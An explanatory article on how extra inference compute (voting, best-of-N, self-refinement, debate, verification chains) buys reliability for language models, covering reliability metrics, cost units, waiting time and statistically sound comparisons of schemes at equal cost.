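# How much reliability each extra unit of inference compute buys, and when it is worth paying for

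## What it means to buy reliability with inference compute

Inference compute is the computation a language model uses to work on a task after it has been trained. Much of the literature calls it test-time compute. Reliability is how often a procedure gives an acceptable result on a stated set of tasks over repeated attempts. A user can vary how much inference compute goes into the same question, and increasing the amount often improves reliability.

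Suppose an office manager pastes the notice clause of a lease into a model and asks for the last day on which the tenant can give notice. The model answers 30 June. The manager then asks the same question ten more times, each in a fresh conversation, and gets 30 June six times, 31 July three times and 1 July once. A few lines of code count these answers and return the most common, 30 June. The extra attempts didn't change the answer for this lease. They help only over many leases, because on some of them a single attempt would have given one of the rarer wrong dates and the vote would have returned the right one. On other leases the model misreads the clause in the same way most of the time, and ten attempts only make the wrong date look well supported.

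The cost of extra inference compute is easier to see than the benefit. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers charge by the token. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, includes a sample usage record with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens. Of the output tokens, 1,024 were reasoning tokens, which the model produces before its answer and the user pays for but does not see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for one of the company's strongest models, lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, an exchange of that size costs about 6 cents, and ten cost about 60 cents.

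### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model generates an answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values give less probable tokens a better chance. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), which deals with generated code, notes that when a model is asked twice at a temperature above zero, the second program sometimes differs from the first by a renamed variable and sometimes uses a different algorithm.

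Outputs still vary in practice at temperature 0, though in theory they should not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering essay from an AI company, traces most of this remaining variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. Users cannot see or control who else is sending requests, so the variation looks random to them.

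A run is one complete attempt by a model at a task. For a question about a lease, a run is a single reply. An agent is a model that works through a longer job by calling tools and reading the results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) counts an agent's whole sequence of model outputs and tool responses as one run. It reports that two runs of the same agent on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. Each later output builds on what came before, so a small early difference can grow into a different plan.

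On any given task, a model has some chance of success, and each run is one draw. Repeating the task can improve reliability only because the results vary between runs. If a model gave the same wrong date every time, ten runs would cost ten times as much as one and the answer would still be wrong.

### The ways of spending more

A "scheme" is any procedure for turning inference compute into an answer or a judgement. The simplest scheme makes a single model call (one request and its reply) and lets the model reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI's guide gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Users can influence the amount of reasoning with an effort setting. Anthropic's *Effort*, the guide to this setting for Claude models, describes five levels, which affect every token in the response, including those in tool calls. The setting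 guides token use without imposing a fixed budget, so at a low level the model still reasons about hard problems, but less than it would at a higher level.

Sampling and voting, the scheme in the lease example, is called self-consistency in the literature. It takes N model calls to produce N answers, and counting the votes uses no model tokens. It needs answers that can match, such as dates, numbers or multiple-choice options, so it doesn't work for essays. Best-of-N also starts from N independent answers, but a verifier chooses one. A verifier is any model, program or test that judges whether an answer is correct. If the verifier is a test suite, best-of-N still takes N model calls. If the verifier is a model that reads all the candidates, it takes N + 1. For example, the version in Mirzaei's *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) draws eight answers and makes nine calls. Yang, Li and colleagues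 (2026) point out in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* that a model's judgement can take as much compute as another answer.

The classic way to use more inference compute, according to *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), is to draw many samples and let a vote or a trained verifier pick one. In self-refinement, the model instead works on a single answer, which it criticises and rewrites. This takes one call plus two for every round, or seven calls for the three rounds that Mirzaei uses. Some versions can stop early. Yang and colleagues return the original answer if the first critique finds no fault, so an easy task takes two calls and a hard one takes three. Mirzaei also runs Reflexion, in which the model decides after each attempt whether to reflect and retry, so the number of calls varies from one to ten.

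A verification chain is a sequence of checks on the steps of an answer, ending in acceptance, repair or refusal. A five-step answer with one model check per step takes six calls, one to generate the answer and five to check it, plus any needed for repairs. The checker may be a program, a general model, or a process reward model, which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a model that evaluates intermediate reasoning steps. Unlike the schemes above, a verification chain can refuse to answer.

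In debate, several instances of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Mirzaei's version has three instances and two rounds and takes nine calls, because each instance gives a first answer before the two rounds of revision. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), each instance gives one answer per round, so three instances and two rounds would make six calls, with a majority vote at the end. Comparisons between papers therefore have to use the number of calls rather than the number of instances and rounds.

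Mixture-of-agents arranges the calls in layers. Several "proposers" answer the question in the first layer, proposers in any middle layers combine the answers from the layer before, and a single "aggregator" in the last layer writes the final answer. With three layers and three proposers in each layer but the last, this takes seven calls. The proposers may be different models or the same one sampled repeatedly. Wunderlich and colleagues note that a debater's input includes the earlier exchanges and so grows with every round, whereas adding a layer to a mixture-of-agents does not lengthen each model's input.

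Finally, a separate overseer, either a model or a person, can judge another model's work without contributing to it. If the overseer is a model, this adds one call per answer in the simplest case. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies a setup that takes at least three calls, in which a proposer answers, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge gives the verdict. An overseer can also work continuously. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that use little compute to inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more. OpenAI says monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads.

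The number of calls gives only a rough estimate of how much compute a method uses. As an illustration, Mirzaei gives round figures of about 300 tokens for a single chain of thought (an answer with its reasoning written out), 1,600 for three rounds of self-criticism, and 2,500 for a debate between three copies of the model over two rounds. Compared with the single chain, self-criticism uses seven times as many calls but a little over five times as many tokens, and debate uses nine times as many calls but a little over eight times as many tokens.

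Wunderlich and colleagues distinguish parallel compute, which goes to more independent attempts, from sequential compute, which goes to more depth in each attempt. Voting is purely parallel, self-refinement is purely sequential, and debate and mixture-of-agents combine the two. Parallel calls can run at the same time, so ten votes need not take ten times as long as one. But sampling several attempts requires being able to discard the failed ones. Yang and colleagues observe that an agent working in a live application can't do this, because its actions change the environment. If it emails the wrong client, it can't discard that attempt and try again. For such tasks, the researchers have the model draft several plans, choose one and carry out only that one.

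### Two purposes under one name

These schemes serve two purposes that papers often conflate. One is to produce a better answer for a user who does not care how the model arrives at it. The other is to help someone decide whether to accept a model's answer that they cannot check unaided.

The confusion is worst for debate, because the word covers both purposes. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes debate for answer generation, where models exchange and revise responses to improve their joint output, from debate for oversight, where a judge uses competing arguments to assess answers that it may be unable to produce or verify alone. Elasky and colleagues likewise distinguish their judge-mediated debate from round-robin discussion with a majority vote. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes debate for oversight as having a human judge assess the arguments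 rather than the underlying task. Researchers classify this use of debate as scalable oversight, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as the study of techniques that may allow less capable systems to oversee and control more capable ones.

The two purposes need different measures of success. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A scheme that raises this to 93 serves the first purpose, and its gain is three failures avoided. For the second purpose, the 100 answers stay the same and only the verdicts on them are scored. A judge who accepts everything gives 90 correct verdicts but catches none of the ten wrong answers. A judge who catches eight of the ten but also rejects six good answers gives 92 correct verdicts. The two judges are nearly equal in accuracy, but the first is worthless to someone worried about wrong answers,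 who would pay a good deal for the second.

One kind of wrong verdict may also do more harm than the other. Elasky and colleagues consider verdicts used as rewards in training, where accepting a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward.

Best-of-N is a borderline case between producing answers and judging them, because it produces an answer by having a verifier judge several candidates. The verifier's task is easier than an overseer's because it only has to prefer a right candidate to a wrong one, and it will usually return a candidate even if all of them are wrong. An overseer facing a single answer has nothing to compare it with and must be able to reject it. Evidence that a scheme improves answers is therefore only weak evidence that it helps a judge, and vice versa.

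### Average gain and marginal gain

A scheme can look like good value overall even when the last part of the spending adds almost no reliability. The invented figures below assume 1,000 questions at 6 cents a run, with the answer chosen by vote when there is more than one run.

| Runs per question | Total cost | Failures | Average cost per failure avoided, against one run | Marginal cost per failure avoided, against the row above |
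|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 200 | – | – |
| 3 | $180 | 120 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 10 | $600 | 85 | $4.70 | $12 |
| 30 | $1,800 | 82 | $14.75 | $400 |

If a failure costs $50 to put right, going from three runs to ten is well worth it, at $12 per failure avoided, but going from ten to thirty is not. Ten runs already prevent 115 of the 118 failures that thirty runs prevent, so the last twenty runs cost $1,200 to prevent three more, or $400 each. A report that compared only the first and last rows would miss this difference. It would accurately state that thirty runs cut failures by 59%, at an average of $14.75 per failure avoided, which makes all thirty runs seem worth buying.

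The average shows whether the whole outlay beat a single run. Someone deciding how much to spend needs the marginal figure, which covers only the next step in spending. A later section defines it formally and extends it to moves between different schemes. The figure also depends on the model and the difficulty of the questions. With a different model or harder questions, the same $1,200 might prevent a hundred failures.

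### Why the price matters now

Users of current models make this choice with every request, even when they don't notice it. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and earlier Opus models default to high, so a customer who switches to Opus 5.5 without setting the effort moves down a level. Anthropic and OpenAI both advise customers to consider whether the extra improvement from a higher level justifies the extra compute. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends starting at high, which already gives most of the gain in capability, and warns that the top level costs more than the one below it, "often for only a small gain". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends starting GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, at medium and going higher if the improvement is worth the added time and tokens. Neither company can say which level is worth paying for on a particular customer's tasks, and Anthropic tells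 customers to run their own tests at several levels.

Developers also base safety arguments on repeated checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes what it calls defence in depth, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further protections after release. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had named safety cases as a goal. A safety case is a comprehensive, structured argument about risk, based on evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The Singapore Consensus expects that scalable oversight techniques can form part of such cases.

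This kind of argument needs a value for each check, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If checks fail independently, the chance that all of them miss a problem is the product of their individual probabilities of missing it. Three independent checks that each miss one problem in ten would together miss one in a thousand. If all three miss the same problems, they still miss one in ten together, and the second and third checks cost money without catching anything the first one missed.

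## Choosing what counts as reliability and what counts as cost

Multiplying probabilities makes independent checks look very strong, but it also means that a model's chance of succeeding every time falls with each additional run. Two models can both score 90% on a benchmark and still differ in how many tasks they get right every time. If one model has a 90% chance of succeeding on each run of any task, and the runs are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row with probability 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%. If the other always fails one task in ten and never fails the rest, it gets 90% of the tasks right all eight times.

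### Success on average, every time, or at least once

Let p be a model's chance of success on one particular task. Average success is the mean of p over all tasks. The rate of success in all k runs, called pass^k, is the mean of p^k. The rate of success in at least one of k runs, called pass@k, is the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table gives all three measures for three invented models, with k = 8.

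| Chance of success, task by task | Average | All eight runs | At least one run of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every task | 90% | 43% | over 99.99% |
| 1 on half the tasks, 0.8 on the other half | 90% | 58% | over 99.99% |
| 1 on nine tasks in ten, 0 on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. Any model that averages 90% will succeed on all eight attempts for between 43% and 90% of tasks, and you can't tell where in that range it falls by testing each task once.

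In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran each problem from the AIME, a mathematics competition, ten times. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, and reported average success separately. One success in ten attempts is useful to a programmer whose test suite can find the attempt that works, but a student who can't tell which answer is right has to pick one, and the chance that it is right is only the average success rate.

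Success in all k runs matters when a model does the same job repeatedly for people who expect the same treatment. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of an airline's agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two. They also point out that an agent with a fixed set of failures is easier to manage than one that might fail anywhere, because its developers can find those failures and guard against them.

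The same power law applies to the steps of a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error on 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it does so on 90%. This gain of 0.9 percentage points, which looks negligible in a single-step score, more than doubles the number of finished tasks. The chance of at least one error reaches 50% after about 69 steps at 99%, and after about 690 at 99.9%. These figures assume that steps fail independently, that every step matters and that nobody repairs a mistake. An agent will do better than the power law predicts if it tests its own work and fixes the mistakes it finds, or if its errors cluster in a few tasks.

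### Withheld answers and serious failures

None of these measures accounts for refusals. A scheme that can refuse to answer needs two measures, precision, which is the share of its answers that are right, and coverage, which is the share of tasks it answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 85 right. With a verification chain added, it refuses 20 of them and gets 76 of the other 80 right. Precision rises from 85% to 95%, while coverage falls from 100% to 80%. The chain does worse on average success, because right answers fall from 85 to 76, but it also cuts wrong answers from 15 to 4. If a wrong answer does harm W and a refusal does harm R, then before counting the cost of compute, the chain is worth using when 15W is more than 4W + 20R, which means a wrong answer must be more than about 1.8 times as bad as a refusal.

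Precision means little without coverage, because a model could reach 100% precision by answering only the easiest question. Refusing to answer when confidence is low improves precision only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure both calibration and discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure.

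Failures also differ in how much damage they do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes severity in agents' work as heavy-tailed, meaning most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues measure risk by multiplying the share of tasks with a rule violation by the average severity of those violations, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. One high-severity violation in 100 tasks therefore counts the same as four low-severity ones, even though an office that can tolerate four small rounding errors may not recover from one deleted database. They leave safety out of their overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters, and they treat any decline in safety as a violation of a hard constraint. But multiplying by average severity can also hide rare disasters, so a user needs the number of severe failures as well.

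### Twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser and colleagues defined twelve metrics for their four dimensions of reliability, which they took from practice in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Agreement between repeated runs in outcome, in the mix of actions, in the order of actions, and in resources used |
| Robustness | Share of accuracy that survives tool faults, changes of data format, and rewordings of the instruction |
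| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score (based on the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome) |
| Safety | Share of tasks without violations, and severity of the violations that occur |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, with refunds, rebookings and cancellations. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. To test robustness, the team reworded each instruction five ways, injected faults with a probability of 0.2, and changed names and formats in the tools' interfaces. Each agent rated its own confidence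 after finishing, and a language model judged the violations.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. But outcome consistency stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded.

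This result is easy to overinterpret because the metrics deliberately factor out accuracy. Outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the model's probability of success, so a model that always fails scores 1, the same as a model that always succeeds. If a new model solves half the time a task that its predecessor never solved, the consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0, even though users would prefer the new model. The overall score is an equal average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and two of the three robustness metrics were already close to their maximum for most models, which left the average less room to rise. The number of failures can therefore fall a lot while the score stays nearly flat. The result does show that a buyer can't infer consistency from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues grant that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly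 consistent, but current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

The test also affects the numbers. When the team compared the 26 sound τ-bench tasks with the full set, nearly every agent looked less predictable on the full set, because a confident, correct agent looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists the task sample, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge among the things that can change how agents rank. Rabanser and colleagues used only one agent set-up per benchmark, and they warn that another could give a different profile.

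### Units of cost

Suppose a user has several candidate answers to a question. The user can have a checker compare them, which takes 8,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, or have the model reason from scratch, which takes 500 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. The table compares these invented options for a model with 70 billion parameters. The rows for operations, memory and machine time use formulas and hardware figures from Wunderlich and colleagues. The last row again uses OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra.

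| Unit | Checking | Reasoning afresh | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 500 | 3,000 | Checking |
| All tokens | 8,500 | 3,500 | Reasoning |
| Arithmetic operations | 1,190 trillion | 490 trillion | Reasoning |
| Model weights moved from memory | 1,100 GB | 6,600 GB | Checking |
| Machine time | 0.20 seconds | 0.53 seconds | Checking |
| Money | 10.5 cents | 15.5 cents | Checking |

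The rankings differ because a token takes longer to write than to read, even though both take about two operations per parameter. The hardware can read a whole input at once, so it moves the model's weights from memory to the processors only once. It writes one token at a time and has to move the weights again for each one. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate the time for arithmetic and the time for memory transfer, and use the longer of the two. They assume eight graphics processors, with 16 requests sharing each transfer, and get about 14 microseconds per token read and 176 per token written.

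If a batch held about 200 requests instead of 16, reading and writing would take equally long per token, and reasoning afresh would also take less machine time. A customer can't see the batch size. The formulas also leave out the memory traffic for the stored context, which grows with the length of the text, and Wunderlich and colleagues caution that real run times depend on software and batching.

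Generated tokens are a reasonable unit for comparing short and long reasoning on the same question. They undercount the compute used in debate, where each instance also reads the others' answers, and are even less suitable for agents, which send the whole transcript back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 210,000 over twenty, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the reading. Providers reduce the cost by storing the processed text (caching) and charging much less to read it again.

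Even so, rereading can be the largest cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded eight models on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with four runs per task. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost despite caching. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they studied more closely, cached text cost more than any other category in every phase, although each output token costs tens of times as much as a cached one.

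The count should also include the calls that judge or combine answers. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) includes them for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On HotPotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document, a single run used 9,162 tokens on average. Three runs plus a call that grouped their final answers used 27,846, just over three times as many. Three runs plus a call that read all three transcripts and wrote a combined answer used 35,398. Subtracting three single runs leaves about 7,900 tokens for that last call, nearly as many as a fourth run would use.

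Some researchers combine resource use and success in one figure by dividing the total money or tokens used by the number of right answers. Moon's *The Price of Thinking* (2026) uses money, and Simhadri uses tokens. This figure includes the resources spent on wrong answers but not the effect of those answers on the user. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Simhadri's plain agent used 4,914 tokens per right answer and got 75.7% right. Adding a call that reviewed and could revise the answer raised these figures to 5,531 tokens and 85.9%. Someone who considered only tokens per right answer would choose the plain agent, which gave 102 more wrong answers per thousand problems.

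### Listed prices and actual bills

Money is the easiest unit to compare across providers, but listed prices are a poor guide to total cost. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared eight reasoning models in pairs on 12 sets of tasks. In 32% of the comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, yet it cost 38% more over all the tasks. These reversals happened mainly because the models used different numbers of reasoning tokens and took different numbers of turns with their tools.

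In an earlier version of the paper, which used nine sets of tasks, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill as if reasoning tokens were free, and the number of reversals fell by 70%. The cost ranking also changed from task to task. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, Gemini 3 Flash cost $219.50 and GPT-5.2 cost $35.10. On SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash cost $16.50 and GPT-5.2 cost $68.70. These figures compare only cost, so the more expensive model may still be the better buy if it is right more often. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues specify that "lower-priced" in their experiments means a lower rate per token, which does not guarantee a lower cost per solved task.

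The cost of running one model on one task can vary widely between runs. When Chen and colleagues gave the same competition problems to three models six times each, the longest run used on average 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and 9.7 times as many in the most extreme case. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of an agent's four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and that token use differed by up to 30 times. The extra spending did not reliably improve accuracy, which rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

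Bai and colleagues also had the agents estimate their own token use before starting. The estimates were systematically too low, and their correlation with actual use was 0.39 at best. Anyone with a fixed budget therefore needs to know the cost of the most expensive runs as well as the mean cost.

### The price of waiting

A provider's bill leaves out the time of the person who waits for the answer. Sun and colleagues add it with a formula:

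full cost = provider's bill + (w × N) ÷ (3,600 × r)

N is the number of tokens the model generates over the whole task, including reasoning, and r is its speed in tokens per second. The wage w is $33.54, the mean hourly wage across all US occupations, and the 3,600 converts seconds to hours. At 50 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens take 200 seconds, and the wait costs $1.86. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the tokens cost 50 cents.

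Including waiting time in the cost can turn a small saving into a large one. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. They compared always using the highest effort setting in their test with starting at the lowest and retrying at the highest only after a failed correctness check. Starting low reduced the bill by 4.8% and the full cost, which includes waiting, by 19.5%. It took less generation time, and waiting made up over 80% of full cost at every setting in the comparison. With GPT-5.6 Luna, starting low raised the bill by 8.2% but lowered full cost by 5.1%, so which policy was cheaper depended on whether waiting was counted.

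Those results depend on the assumption that the user can do nothing else until the model finishes. On a set of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average task at the top setting was billed at $1.24 and cost $4.62 with waiting included. If the user were blocked for only a fifth of the wait, the full cost would be $1.92. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that people do other things while an agent runs, but cite evidence that switching between tasks also has drawbacks. For a job that runs overnight, w is close to zero, so the bill is an adequate measure of the full cost.

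The formula can also understate the wait, because it leaves out time spent queuing, reading the input and running tools. It overstates the wait for parallel calls, because N adds up the tokens of every call, whereas a user who requests ten votes at once waits only for the slowest.

Response time and price can also grow at very different rates. On 500 of the hardest questions from the MATH benchmark, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the reasoning models of the time cost 10 to 100 times as much per query as other models but took at most about ten times as long. A lawyer with a client on the phone might willingly pay the higher price, while a company processing a million documents overnight would care mostly about the bill.

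### Matching the measures to the use

The measure of reliability should depend on the consequences of a failure, and the measure of cost on which resource is scarcest. Much depends on whether someone can catch the model's errors before they cause harm. Rabanser and colleagues observe that unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable in an assistant whose work a person oversees, but not in a system that acts on its own.

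| Use | Measure of reliability | Measure of cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews each answer before using it | Average success | Bill plus the time spent waiting and reviewing |
| An agent does the same job repeatedly and unattended | Success in all k runs, with a separate count of severe failures | Bill for the whole transcript, including checks |
| A test suite picks out a working answer | Solved at least once in k runs | Bill for all k runs, plus the cost of testing |
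| People act on answers they can't check | Precision and coverage | Bill plus the cost of handling refusals |
| An operator runs a model on its own hardware | Whichever of these fits the task | Machine time at the actual batch size |

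## Comparing schemes at equal cost

Researchers often test a new scheme against a single run, although the scheme may use five to twenty times as much compute. A gain in such a test is weak evidence for the scheme's idea, because many ways of using ten times the compute improve on one run. Mirzaei gives an example with a model of 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A debate between three copies of the model was right 74.0% of the time and generated 2,539 tokens per question, while a single sampled answer was right 70.1% of the time and used 297 tokens. Plain voting with 2,539 tokens would have been right 79.2% of the time.

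A scheme should therefore be compared with the simplest one that can use the same budget. For questions with short answers, that is sampling and voting, which only requires repeated runs and works with any number of them.

### The 2024 comparison

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared seven schemes under the same limits of up to 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting used 20 samples, debate used six instances over three rounds (18 calls), and Reflexion made up to ten attempts with nine reflections between them (19 calls). Voting regularly beat debate and Reflexion on four of five sets of questions, and did about as well on the fifth, HotPotQA. The main exception was Tree of Thoughts, which searches through partial solutions and discards the unpromising ones. With GPT-4, it beat voting by a wide margin on an arithmetic puzzle, but with the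 weaker GPT-3.5, it did worse than voting.

The results were point estimates from 100 questions per set, with no confidence intervals or significance tests. Mirzaei estimates that with a sample of that size, the difference between two schemes is uncertain by 3 to 8 points either way, which is more than many of the differences being measured.

A shared cap also doesn't make costs equal, because schemes use different fractions of it. Yang and colleagues capped two schemes at four times the output of one attempt. On programming tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, self-revision cost 1.7 cents per task, because the model usually approved its first answer and stopped. The other scheme, which drew three candidates and had the model choose one, cost 7.7 cents. The researchers say that their budgets are allowances, and they report the actual costs alongside them.

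### Building the voting curve

Mirzaei's procedure, published in July 2026, compares each scheme with voting at the scheme's own measured cost. It has five steps.

1. Draw 16 independent answers to every question and record the length and final answer of each.
2. Pick N of the 16 at random, take the majority answer, and note whether it is right and how many tokens those N answers took. Do this 200 times for each of eight values of N from 1 to 16. The averages form a curve of accuracy against cost.
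3. Run the scheme under test on the same questions and count every token it generates, including critiques, messages between instances and checks that never reach the user.
4. Find the accuracy of voting at that cost, by drawing a straight line between the two nearest points on the curve.
5. Subtract the accuracy of voting from the accuracy of the scheme.

Using the pool takes 16 answers per question, whereas running each of the eight values of N separately would take 52. Reusing answers is legitimate because N answers picked at random from 16 independent ones have the same distribution as N fresh ones. The estimates are least stable at N = 16, since there is only one way to pick 16 answers from the pool.

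In the debate example, 2,539 tokens are enough for about 8.5 answers, which falls between the points for eight and twelve votes. A user could achieve the interpolated figure by taking twelve votes on about one question in seven and eight on the rest. The figure slightly understates what voting can achieve, because the real curve lies above the straight line between those points, so the comparison slightly favours the scheme under test.

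The result also depends on how compute is measured. Mirzaei counts only generated tokens, which favours schemes with long inputs. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) gave debate and voting the same number of model calls, and the two generated nearly the same number of tokens. But with input included, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, and it took 1.6 times as long. When Mirzaei counted input tokens as well, best-of-N's largest deficit against voting grew from 14.1 points to 16.8.

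Comparing schemes at one budget is not enough either, because their ranking can change as the budget grows. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) proposes a scheme that weighs answers by testing the claims in them, and plots the results of this scheme and of voting against the number of tokens each actually used. The new scheme gains more steadily in several settings, but the two curves sometimes cross at intermediate budgets. *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026) handles this by comparing all its schemes at 100,000, 300,000 and 1,000,000 tokens.

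Voting is not always the right baseline. For essays, a scheme has to beat an alternative at the same cost, such as best-of-N with a simple verifier. If a model has an effort setting, one longer run is as simple a way to spend more as several short ones, so a scheme built on that model should beat both.

### How many questions are enough

A scheme's score is an estimate from a sample of questions. If the scheme gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 1,000 questions at 70% accuracy, that is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 2.8 points, either way, so the true accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 73%. If two such schemes each answer a separate set of 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the difference between their scores extends 4.0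 points either way.

Giving both schemes the same questions narrows that interval at no extra cost. Questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, leaving only those on which the schemes differ. Suppose scheme A gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and scheme B gets 730. B alone is right on 80 questions and A alone on 50. The standard error of the difference is √(80 + 50 − 30²/1,000) ÷ 1,000, or 1.1 points.

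| Analysis of the same scores | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As if each scheme had its own questions | 3.0 points | −1.0 to 7.0 |
| Paired by question | 3.0 points | 0.8 to 5.2 |

McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses the same two counts. It calculates how often 130 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 80 to 50, which is about one time in a hundred.

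Averaging over repeated runs can narrow the interval further. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise between runs on the same question. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with only 164 questions, two typical models that each solve about half the questions must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and many runs per question. Across many benchmarks, Wang finds that noise between runs is usually larger than noise from the choice of questions in paired comparisons.

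More runs can't remove the noise from the choice of questions, though. Ten runs on each of 100 questions give 1,000 results, but these aren't independent, and a formula that treats them as if they were gives a confidence interval that is too narrow. Treating each question, with all its runs, as one unit corrects this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) groups several wordings of one question in the same way, and cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

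Mirzaei's intervals come from bootstrapping whole questions. A program draws 150 questions at random from the 150 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the scheme and the voting curve. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. In the debate example, the 5.2-point deficit has an interval of 0.7 to 10.0 points.

Mirzaei warns that these intervals may be too narrow for the schemes that involve randomness, because each ran only once. That seems too cautious. Sida Wang's analysis implies that when every question gets one independent run, the spread of results across questions already includes the noise between runs. A single run per question only prevents us from separating that noise from the variation between questions.

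A more serious limit is that the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. The median standard error was 2.6 points, and Mirzaei concludes from this that the design can identify differences of about five or six points. But the test would detect a true difference of 5.1 points (1.96 standard errors) only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference would have to be 2.8 standard errors, or 7.3 points. If a scheme were truly three points better than voting, the test would probably have missed the difference.

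### Many comparisons and many configurations

When there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty, and 36 independent tests give at least one false alarm 84% of the time. Mirzaei therefore uses Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The deficit in the debate example is not significant after correction for the seven schemes in that setting (p = 0.11), although its uncorrected interval excludes zero. Of the 36 comparisons, ten show a scheme significantly worse than voting when Mirzaei corrects within each setting, two do when he corrects across all 36, and none shows a scheme significantly better.

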